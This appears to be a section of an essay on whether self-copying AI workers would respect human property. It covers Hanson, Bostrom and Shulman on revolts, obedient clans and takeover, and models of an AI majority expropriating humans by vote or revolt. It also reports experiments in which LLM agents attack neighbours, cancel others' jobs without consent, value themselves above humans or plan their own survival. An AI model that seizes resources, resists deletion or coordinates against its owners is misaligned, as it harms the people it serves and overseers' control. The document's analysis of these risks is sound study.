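Politicians and companies have begun to make specific proposals. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), which according to The Decoder would pay some of the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. In June, the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies (Hale, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, 2026). A survey found wide support for the idea (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI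 Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) questions the motives of Anthropic and OpenAI, suggesting that they may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that technology companies are a poor fit for a model that countries such as Norway built on very different industries.

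Cameron puts the value of Sanders's proposed fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get about $800, so payouts would have to grow enormously before they could replace wages. Like any other owner, the fund would also face dilution. If it spent all its dividends, bought no shares in newer companies, and was diluted at the historical American rate, its half of the industry would shrink to about 4 per cent after six doublings. Reinvesting the dividends would slow or prevent this, but people who had already lost their jobs would have to wait for the money.

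## Which dispositions selection would favour

All of these proposals assume that AI workers will keep treating humans' shares and land titles as valid. Whether they do depends partly on what sort of minds they have, and copying can make some sorts far more common than others. A lineage, meaning a mind and all the copies descended from it, can buy more copies if it earns more for each dollar it costs to run, so any disposition that raises this return will spread. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out, evolution doesn't require DNA or even living things.

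### How copying changes values

The economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart modelled this process in a 1990 paper, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, and Robin Hanson relied on it in his 1994 essay. If children inherit their parents' values, then after enough generations the most common values should be those that support the largest population the available technology can sustain. If technology keeps improving, the most common values should be those that support the fastest sustainable growth. On this view, people value comfort and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors raise children. Hanson regarded Europe's small families as a temporary exception, caused by rapid changes in how people live. He thought groups that want very large families might eventually dominate, but that this would take so long that the world would change first.

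Copying removes the delay, because ems can go through many rounds of copying in a year and a copy inherits its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits its parents'.

Suppose two lineages of equal size put their spare income into new copies. The first grows by 10 per cent a month. The second does the same work but spends some of its income on concerts, so it grows by 5 per cent. After 50 months the first lineage is ten times as large as the second, and after 100 months it is more than a hundred times as large. If the concerts improved the second lineage's work enough to earn back more than they cost, the second lineage would grow faster instead. Hanson therefore expected selection to remove "frills" that add too little to long-term productivity, rather than to make ems as poor as possible.

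Falling wages start the selection, because the ems who accept the lowest pay make the most copies of themselves. Hanson meant the lowest pay for a given amount of work, so a fast worker can undercut a slow one and still earn more per hour.

Selection eventually favours whatever brings the lineage the highest long-run return, whether that is training, rest or more copies. Ems that dislike copying become a small part of the population. Ems that copy themselves wildly because they enjoy the company are numerous at first but lose out later, because too many of their copies were poor investments.

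Selection would change attitudes to death too. A copy might have the chance to try a venture with a 10 per cent chance of earning enough to buy 20 copies. If the venture fails, the copy runs out of money and the owner of its hardware deletes it. Most people would refuse, but a lineage that sends 100 copies on 100 separate ventures of this kind ends up with about 200 copies on average. Hanson expected selection to favour ems who see such a deletion as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

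Selection would not favour the same boldness when a whole lineage is at stake. If all 100 copies depend on a single venture, there is a 90 per cent chance that none survives. Hanson suggested in a footnote that ems would come to value the returns from any short period roughly by their logarithm. An em with such values would refuse a gamble with equal chances of doubling its wealth and losing two thirds of it.

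Investors could speed up this selection because, unlike natural evolution, they have foresight. A lender can search for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson also feared that someone would try to change ems' values with simulated drugs or torture, restarting the same saved mind after each attempt.

### Traits that do not pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered how far such a process might go. In one scenario, ems start paying specialist software to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and eventually their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result may be a rich and technically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work.

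Bostrom wanted to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, but he did not claim that either outcome was likely. Humour and music might survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, but he doubted it. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and future minds could show their abilities by hiring auditors to inspect them directly.

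Selection works against many of the traits human owners have. Bostrom calls conscious beings who enjoy things for their own sake *eudaemonic*, and he distinguishes two ways others might outcompete them. Eudaemonic beings might lose all their resources and die out, or they might keep what they have indefinitely while their share of total wealth shrinks, as a slow owner's does.

Bostrom questioned whether eudaemonic owners could protect their property in the long run. More efficient competitors might take it in a coup or through a series of small assaults, or they might get governments to pass laws in their favour. Each side could steal from the other, but he expected the more productive side to gain on balance.

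However, he thought alliances in any war would probably shift, with both kinds of agent on every side. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting their allies scan them, some eudaemonic agents could join the eventual winners and be safe from then on. Human owners with useful AI allies might therefore survive a conflict that ruined other owners.

Bostrom proposed changing which traits selection favours, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising eudaemonic minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he argued that the policy would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

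### Whether workers would accept eviction

Lenders want borrowers who repay, so they would also favour the docile minds that Caplan expected owners to copy. Such minds have little reason to challenge anyone's property as long as they can earn a living. Their behaviour is harder to predict once they can no longer pay for their hardware.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, put this problem to Hanson in November 2008. He imagined Google's servers running millions of copies of an em called Alice, all working as programmers. Then a new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices know Google will soon delete them. Shulman asked whether they would accept deletion or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners, perhaps with help from other ems who expected to be deleted too. He thought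 numbers, ability and weapons often count for more than legal title, so owners would probably lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make ems obey.

Hanson answered that people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people when their culture was poor and taught them to. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could introduce new versions gradually, use separate hardware for copies that would become obsolete at the same time, and train each clan in several skills so that no single change would wipe it out. They could test ems in simulated revolts and copy only the peaceful ones. Other copies of Alice could even own the hardware and carry out the evictions. If ems insisted, owners might have to promise them retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world, but societies that managed without this promise would have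 an advantage.

Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but he worried that anyone who can get whole clans to submit to deletion can also raise an obedient army of ems and try to take over the world. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice comes close to producing a world dictatorship.

Selection supports Hanson's side up to a point. If a clan resisted eviction, lenders would avoid it afterwards, and clans that left peacefully would take over its jobs. But lenders can learn which clans to avoid only if the early revolts fail.

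### Clans that would sacrifice their members

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would indeed produce ems who accept deletion. They would sacrifice themselves for the shared aims of a group of related ems, and this motive should worry owners. Shulman calls such a group a *superorganism*.

A superorganism would be very productive. It could save an em at its most rested and alert, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy, and start the next task from the saved version. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for short tasks. It could also teach a million copies in different ways and keep only the best. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would object to both practices. At subsistence wages, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid these ems for hardware.

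The necessary attitude is not especially rare. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A patriotic soldier might also accept death any number of times if other copies of her could carry on her life's projects.

Members of a superorganism could trust each other without courts. The group could test one mind's loyalties thoroughly, make as many copies as it wanted, and replace each copy before its values had time to change. This would let a copy clan limit its own numbers and keep its prices high without worrying about cheats. It would also help the clan fight. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers, self-interested people would see this as a disaster, while a superorganism could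 replace its losses with new hardware built from the spoils.

Willingness to die makes property more secure by giving ems less reason to resist eviction, but it also makes them much better at seizing property if their clan decides to.

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) accepts that shared values make coordination easier, but doubts that very large groups would share them. Loyalty is usually stronger in a team or a company than in a nation. A clan of copies that keeps restarting from one saved mind also loses much of what its copies learn, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. Humans are already well adapted to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

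Hanson also argued that property, contracts and trade provide most of the same gains at lower cost. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough. Selection would favour ems who keep such agreements, but a superorganism would require much stronger selection. Clans would already need property law to protect them from theft and enslavement by other clans, so applying it among their own members would cost little more.

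This is a good argument about ordinary work, where a court can settle disputes. It is weaker for a conspiracy to seize property, because no court would enforce the conspirators' agreement. They would have to trust each other, which copies with the same values can do. Hanson himself expected all the workers in some jobs to be copies of one highly trained em, which would make it a bit easier for them to work together. If the job is guarding data centres, a clan of copies could be dangerous even if it is not very large.

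### Machines that make more of themselves

People could also lose their income without a revolt or broken contract. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine. Each machine divides its output between consumer goods and new machines that run the same software. Because production uses up the old machines, a well-behaved machine makes exactly one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods.

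In a simplified version, the supply of electricity is fixed and total output is 20 times the square root of the number of machines. People do best with 100 machines, which produce 200 units, of which 100 are replacements and 100 are consumer goods. Then a software error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. Its descendants multiply, and each machine gets less electricity. Growth stops at 400 machines, when output has doubled to 400 units but all of them are replacements, so people get no consumer goods.

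The owners of electricity, the scarce resource in this economy, do not benefit from owning it. The machines end up producing only machines, so any firm that paid for electricity would make a loss, and the price of electricity falls to zero. On the hypothetical island, landowners grew rich because machine workers produced things that people wanted.

The market can prevent this if buyers understand each machine's software perfectly. Nobody then pays anything for machines that copy themselves too much, so their owners have no reason to power the extra copying. But Ely and Szentes prove that slightly imperfect knowledge is not enough. Suppose buyers see only a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made. If a mutant makes h copies, its numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least:

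h × G(1 + a − h)

Here a is the largest possible measurement error, and G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction, and large errors are steadily rarer than small ones. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies has a 1 per cent advantage, and its measurement looks suspicious only 0.5 per cent of the time. A mutant that makes 1.005 copies has half the advantage but only a quarter of the risk of looking suspicious. Some mutant is close enough to normal to spread, however good the measurement is.

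The result depends on strong assumptions. The errors have to become gradually rarer towards their limit, because a sharp cut-off could expose even small mutations. The result also assumes that buyers treat every measurement within the normal range as equally good, that nobody can rewrite the software, and that owners keep supplying all their electricity even when they get nothing for it. Real owners would probably notice consumer goods disappearing and cut the power, but they would have to act together, because one small owner who stopped would make almost no difference.

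None of these machines needs to have preferences. *An Economy of AI Agents* treats the preferences that evolution would give AI agents as a separate question.

### Whether selection rewards taking property

Selection favours a disposition to rob human owners only if the robber's own lineage keeps enough of the proceeds, so a lineage that is good at growing will not necessarily try to rob them.

Suppose the island's 8 million machines belong to 1,000 clans of 8,000 copies each, and people own all the land. One clan leads a successful revolt and loses a tenth of its members. The surviving machines divide the land equally, and the extra income lets their population grow to about 27 million. An ordinary clan grows from 8,000 copies to 27,000, but the clan that led the revolt grows to only 24,300. Every clan has gained, but the leading clan makes up a smaller share of the population than it would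 if another clan had led the revolt.

The result changes if the leaders keep more land than the rest. With 1 per cent of the land, their clan would end up about ten times as large as an average one. With all of it, they could use the rent to support more and more copies of themselves, until wages no longer covered the cost of running a copy and every clan without land died out. The other clans would therefore have almost as much reason as the human owners to stop a clan that meant to keep all the land.

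A clan shaped by selection should also be wary of gambling everything on a revolt. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to triple the clan's wealth or to destroy nine tenths of it. The average result is a gain of 55 per cent, but a clan that wins once and loses once has only 30 per cent of its original wealth left.

These calculations probably overstate how well selection could prepare minds for such a decision, because selection works through differences that recur and a takeover of all human property can happen only once. Minds pay debts and send honest bills every day, so lenders and customers can learn which ones to trust. Small thefts recur too, and an AI worker that runs a few unauthorised copies of itself keeps the proceeds within its lineage and risks little each time. In Ely and Szentes's model, the smallest deviations were the hardest to stop. Selection therefore seems more likely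 to produce workers who pay their debts and quietly steal a little than workers who are eager to revolt. It is less clear what those workers would do if a revolt looked certain to succeed.

A company that owns AI workers keeps what they earn. It orders more copies of whichever model makes it the most money, so selection could favour AIs that help their owner take property from other people. In that case, some humans would lose their wealth to other humans.

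### How training differs from blind selection

So far, people direct most of the variation and selection among AI models. Developers change a model deliberately, rather than through random mutation, and can test and discard it before it has any descendants. Ordinary error correction can also make copies exact, which prevents variation between them. Bostrom warned that new traits could still appear when minds learn or when someone combines parts of different minds.

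The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AIs the drives for self-preservation and dominance that animals have. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands. A shepherd who breeds dogs, for instance, keeps the puppies that leave the sheep alone. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), written by one of the two, repeats their warning that AIs could be a grave danger if they escaped human supervision.

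Selection can reward the wrong trait even when people supervise it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Success in this model depends on a lineage's long-run growth, so the lineage of a mediocre AI that designs excellent successors eventually outgrows that of an excellent AI that designs poor ones. Fitness, meaning the computing power people award, can fall over time. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of leaving a permanently unchanged copy of itself, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any AI can reach.

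That is good for people only if they reward the right things. Suppose evaluators give an AI up to 10 points for useful work and, without realising it, up to 2 points for deceiving them. If AIs can earn both kinds of points, those that score close to 12 will come to dominate the population, and they will be both very useful and very deceptive. Harris suggests basing rewards on objective tests instead of human judgement. This works well for computing tasks with checkable answers. It is much harder to test whether an AI would leave someone's property alone when it could safely take it, because the AI may recognise the test.

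Competition between developers also limits their control. If docile minds are less productive, a developer that insists on them will lose customers to one that doesn't, just as Bostrom's eudaemonic country falls behind its rivals. Customers want an AI that obeys them and doesn't steal from them, but they have less reason to pay extra for one that respects other people's property, unless the law makes them pay for what it takes from others.

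## What experiments and deployed agents show so far

A few research groups have begun to test what AI agents do when they run short of resources and could take someone else's. Most of the scarcity is simulated and the samples are small, but some agents have needed real money to keep running.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In an early experiment, *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues (2018) added Malthus's mechanism to this training by dividing their programs into subpopulations and letting each one grow when its average reward rose. Competition from the growing populations pushed the programs to try strategies they would not otherwise have reached, and they became better at dividing up work than programs that train only against themselves. The simulation had no wealthy owners, so it did not test whether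 their wealth would be secure.

### Simulated scarcity

Sugarscape is a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, rebuilt it with language models making the decisions. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stand still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies if it runs out. It can also give energy to its neighbours, or kill them and take theirs. The instructions list these options but give the agent no goal, not even survival.

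Copies of the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially for 200 steps when energy was plentiful and sharing and attacking were switched off. Most reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy. The researchers ran this experiment with only one cheap model because the computing bill grew with the population.

They then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy source anywhere. The models behaved very differently:

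| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so there were probably about six trials of each kind. GPT-4o's drop from 83 to 17 per cent would then be a drop from five attacks to one. The only change was an added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model acts to fit the kind of story it picks up from cues.

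The scarcity was identical for all eight models, so the differences between them must come from how their developers built and trained them. Fortune (2026) reports similar differences among five simulated societies that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days each. Four ran on a single model each and one on a mixture. The Sugarscape victims were as poor as their attackers, so the result is a better guide to robbery among the desperate than to what poor agents would do to rich owners.

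In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Such obedience would help an owner who wants to delete obsolete copies, but Shulman's argument about superorganisms suggests that it would also be useful to a military commander.

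### Gifts, sabotage and elections

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small open models lost energy for every token they produced, with the larger ones losing more, and earned energy by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out stopped until another agent gave it some. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times, for 30 rounds each time.

When the instructions told each agent to maximise its own energy, no agent in the basic version gave any away. After one line was changed to tell agents to maximise the group's total, one model spent 29 per cent of its turns on gifts. Most gifts went to the two largest models, which quickly used them up, and some of the smaller models ran out as a result. Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in all.

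Under the selfish instruction, the three smallest models earned between 1.1 and 1.4 units for every unit they spent, while the two largest earned about half a unit or less and always ran out. This fits the argument that a worker with low subsistence costs can survive on an income that ruins one with high costs. When every model paid the same price per token, all five survived.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus a little each time it called the model. Agents could gain energy only by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day. In the 12 main worlds, agents earned 944 units and used about 3,800 at the experiment's rates, so most of the energy they used came from their starting supply. The average agent lasted about 11 of the 25 days.

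The agents still helped each other. Of 34 gifts to agents that could not pay the next day's charge, 30 kept the recipient alive for at least another day. The agents made only one transfer in four worlds where running out had no consequences, compared with 41 in matching worlds where it did.

The agents also held elections. In half of the main worlds, the winner decided who got the puzzles, and in the other half the winner had only a title and the system assigned puzzles at random. Winners with power gave themselves more of the work and energy became more unequal, but fewer puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time any agent was shut out of work fell. Some agents traded votes for access to puzzles without being told to, and they kept doing so even when energy no longer mattered. If the rules give agents political power, they may therefore use it to their own advantage even when they are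 not poor.

### Taking other people's computing time

The agents in those worlds acted for themselves, but most commercial agents work for someone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when agents working for different people share a resource. It tested five models in 77 scenarios involving a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group bookings and a queue for software changes.

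In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The budget was too small for all of the jobs, and any agent could cancel or shrink any job. On average, agents based on GPT and Qwen models did this to a colleague's job without agreement or warning 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Another copy of Claude judged whether there had been consent, and one of the study's researchers works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be useful.

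This is closer to expropriation than the Sugarscape attacks were, because no agent was about to die and the agents took computing time from one person to give it to another. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without them. A company that judges its agents by total output would therefore tend to select the ones that take over other people's jobs, much as careless evaluators in Harris's model reward deception.

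The teams cooperated poorly. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent working for everyone achieved 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents did something during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar failure.

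These agents' trouble sharing a computing budget is weak evidence that AI workers are unlikely to organise a revolt. The agents had conflicting assignments, which copies pursuing a common aim would not have, and the problem was easy to reduce. When Paliskara and colleagues added one agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others, the Claude teams did better at every size. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent.

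### How models value humans and AIs

Another way to study attitudes is to offer a model many hypothetical choices and infer its values from what it chooses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses this method to estimate exchange rates between the things a model values. If a model is indifferent between a benefit to one person and the same benefit to ten others, it values the first person's wellbeing ten times as highly as each of the others'.

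By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of the average middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. When asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's, even though its choices showed that it did.

GPT-4o is an old model, and its answers had no consequences. The exchange rates also concern wellbeing, and valuing someone's wellbeing is different from respecting their property. Like many humans, a model could put its own wellbeing first and still leave other people's money alone.

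### Agents that pay their own bills

For *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and access to the internet in spring 2026. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had to pay for their own computing. None earned enough to keep running before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers kept them running with $15 a day, which they called a basic income. The first money any agent earned independently came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's basic income, for a book of essays the agent had written.

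Masumori and colleagues attribute this partly to phone checks and tests for human users, which keep agents out of many websites. They also found that a model that can solve assigned problems is much worse at finding problems it could solve to cover its expenses. This seriously limits an AI worker that owns itself, but it matters little to a company that assigns its AI workers jobs.

The agents did not try to seize resources or escape their controls, and Masumori and colleagues report no case of one copying itself. They did design a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to a new computer once the other agents agreed that its old host had died. Before most of this happened, the researchers had deleted a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power, and told the agents they were artificial life. These changes make the agents' failure to seize resources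 a little more reassuring and their interest in survival less surprising. Humans also controlled the money and could stop any agent.

The company iLands has tried something similar on a much larger scale. It sells computing in credits, about 1,000 to the dollar, and a new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement that Smith (2026) reposted in September that more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 credits a day. At that rate, the starting credits last between two and six weeks. An agent that runs out of credits goes into a recoverable sleep, and 173 had done so.

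At a subsistence cost of 23 cents a day, a single $25 job would support an agent for more than three months, but most agents seem to have had trouble finding one. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes agents emailing strangers to offer fact-checks for $20 or descriptions of surveillance footage. One email had the subject line "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". The philosopher Jeff Sebo received about 40 of these emails in a week, most of them asking for paid work or a donation. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), a freelance writer describes receiving more than a dozen in three days, many offering to do his own kind of research for around $25.

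Tang said that neither the company nor any person had directed the emails. These agents begged and advertised when they were short of money, although they may have had few chances to steal. They also competed directly with a human freelancer, charging a price he would struggle to live on.

By late October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* listed 77,508 active agents and advertised individual earnings of $20 to $105. The company chose these success stories, so they are weak evidence of what a typical agent earns. The population had nearly tripled in six weeks, but this growth was not Malthusian, because people create the agents and Tang said the company was covering much of the running cost.

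### How many agents are really on their own

Other developers use cryptocurrency, which lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. TBPN Digest (2026) describes Conway, a project whose agents can rent computers and pay for their own AI models without a human approving each purchase. Each agent is meant to earn enough to cover its costs.

Counts of AI agents can overstate how many act autonomously or are in use. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) finds that the vast majority of the cryptocurrency investment "agents" it surveyed do not trade autonomously. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public registry that gained more than 170,000 agents in its first few months and concludes that far fewer were genuinely in use.

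The registry also lets users review agents, and the same study flags 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the network, as probable fakes controlled by someone posing as many people. This weakens the argument that lenders and customers would learn which copy clans to trust, because a clan with a bad record could take a new name and fake good reviews.

### Selection has barely started

Human developers trained all of the language models in these studies, mostly to be helpful, and the agents' behaviour reflects that training as well as their circumstances. Prompts also affected their behaviour, as the game sentence and the two energy goals showed. An AI worker whose ancestors survived thousands of rounds of copying by earning more than they cost might behave quite differently from these agents.

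The nearest thing to such a lineage is probably Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024. As *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes it, agents there have their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for their computing, and breed successors. Some lines have died out, descendants have come to behave differently from one another, and some agents have exploited loopholes in the platform. But these agents depend on speculators to buy their tokens, so selection may favour attracting attention over doing useful work.

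*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes simpler programs that rent servers with Bitcoin and copy themselves onto them, following economic settings inherited from their parents. The developers tested them on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full-scale release. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a project that removes the training goal, so agents in a virtual environment change only because some survive and others do not. Such a population could show which dispositions selection produces when no human chooses them, but its members would have no customers to please or owners to pay.

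## What theories of redistribution predict for a poor AI majority

None of these experiments included a rich minority whose property a poor majority could vote to tax or fight to take. Economists and political scientists have studied that situation among humans for decades, and their models are general enough to try applying to AI workers.

Suppose the world has 8 billion humans, who own all the land and no longer work, and 8 trillion self-owning AI workers. Korinek calls such AIs "emancipated but broke". As on the hypothetical island, a third of output goes to landowners as rent, and each AI earns the $10 a day it costs to run. Wages total $80 trillion a day. Rents total $40 trillion a day, or $5,000 for each human. The average income of humans and AIs together is about $15 a day.

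### How much a poor majority would vote to take

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) describes an economy in which people vote on a single tax rate for all earned income, and the government divides the revenue equally. Richer people prefer lower rates, so the voter with the median income decides the rate. A few very high incomes usually pull the average above the median, so this voter gets back more than she pays.

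She would vote to make everyone's income equal if taxes had no effect on how much people work. Because people work less when taxes rise, she stops at the rate where:

ȳ + t · (dȳ/dt) = y_d

Here t is the tax rate, ȳ is average income and y_d is the deciding voter's own income. The left side is the extra money per head that a slightly higher rate brings in, after allowing for lost work, and the right side is the extra tax that voter pays. Suppose average income is $300 a day without taxes and falls by $2 for each percentage point of tax, while her own income stays at $200. She chooses a rate of 25 per cent, paying $50 and receiving $62.50. A voter with an average income or more would choose no tax.

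Meltzer and Richard argue that governments grew during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because poorer people gained the vote, which lowered the deciding voter's income. But in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy does not always reduce inequality.

In the world of 8 trillion AIs, the deciding voter is an AI with $10 a day, well below the average of $15. The usual limit on taxes might also disappear. People in the model work less when taxes rise because they enjoy leisure, but an AI that has no use for leisure would work just as hard at any tax rate. The model also leaves out property, which is the humans' only source of income in this example. Adding land makes the prediction worse for them, because a tax on rent does not reduce the amount of land.

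The AI majority would therefore vote to take all the rent. If the government divided it equally among everyone, each AI's income would rise from $10 to $15. Each human's income would fall from $5,000 to $5, which is too little to live on for a human who needs $25 a day.

The AIs could avoid this outcome very cheaply. Leaving every human $25 a day would cost each AI 2.5 cents a day, and leaving them $200 would cost 20 cents. Even a slight concern for humans might be enough to keep them alive, though not to keep them rich.

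The AIs also have less to gain if land earns a smaller share of output. If that share were 5 per cent, as it is for natural resources now, each human would receive about $530 a day in rent and each AI would gain only 53 cents a day by taking it.

### How copying uses up the gain

An AI that has an income of $15 a day and costs $10 a day to run can save up for another copy. If each new copy also receives an equal share of the rent, copying continues until income per AI falls to $10 a day.

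Before the vote, a copy lived on its wage, which was two thirds of output per worker. Now it receives all of output per worker, $15 at first. In the fixed-land production function, with land's share a equal to 1/3, output per worker is inversely proportional to the cube root of the workforce. It falls to $10 when the workforce has grown by a factor of (15/10)³, or about 3.4.

| | Before the vote | Just after | When copying stops |
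|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers | 8 trillion | 8 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Output per day | $120 trillion | $120 trillion | $270 trillion |
| Wage per copy | $10 | $10 | $6.67 |
| Rent per copy | $0 | $5 | $3.33 |
| Income per copy | $10 | $15 | $10 |

For any land share a, the workforce grows by a factor of (1/(1 − a))^(1/a), which varies surprisingly little with a. If land earns only 5 per cent of output, the vote raises each AI's income by about 5 per cent, yet the population still grows 2.8-fold before the gain disappears.

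Existing copies would enjoy the extra income for a while. At the six-month doubling time of OpenAI's computing power, a 3.4-fold increase in their number would take just under a year, or somewhat longer if copying slowed as the gain shrank. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience that time as almost nine centuries.

Copies that care about their own income would do even better by paying the rent only to copies that exist on the day of the vote. New copies would then have to live on their wages, which are already as low as they can go, so the population would stay at 8 trillion unless existing copies paid for more. Each existing copy could keep its $15, but as a small landlord it would have the same reason to worry about how later copies might vote as the humans had.

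Clans may want the transfer for a different reason. Hanson argued that ems who make many copies of themselves show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer copy, just as parents accept the expense of children. A clan with such values would be pleased to have 3.4 times as many members, all at subsistence. But a clan that wants to be larger than its rivals gains nothing if every clan grows by the same factor.

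The other 19 trillion copies cannot vote for the transfer because they do not exist yet. Whether the transfer is good for them depends on whether a life at subsistence is worth living, which is the test Hanson's lawyer applied before agreeing to be copied.

### When promises are not enough

Humans might refuse to let AIs vote. But *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why a rich elite sometimes gives a poor majority the vote even though it would rather not.

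In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can take over the economy by revolting, but a revolt destroys part of it. They can revolt only at certain times, perhaps because they are seldom well organised. When a revolt threatens, the elite can offer money, but the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. If the elite gives them the vote instead, the poor can set taxes themselves even when no revolt threatens. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the British prime minister Earl Grey, who told parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

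Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, reduces the decision to revolt to whether the poor as a group would gain. They gain only if the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. In the AI example, the rich receive a third. A revolt that destroyed a fifth of output would leave $96 trillion a day, or $12 for each AI. One that destroyed half would leave $7.50 each, less than a copy costs to run. AI workers depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres, so they would have to win without doing much damage to them.

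Now suppose the AIs expect a revolt to destroy a fifth of output, so that each copy would gain $2 a day. Humans could match this by paying every copy $2 a day, at a cost of 40 per cent of their rent. But if a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten and humans pay only in those years, even handing over all the rent would bring each copy an average of just 50 cents a day, so patient AIs would rather revolt. Occasional payments would satisfy them only if the threat returned in at least four years out of ten.

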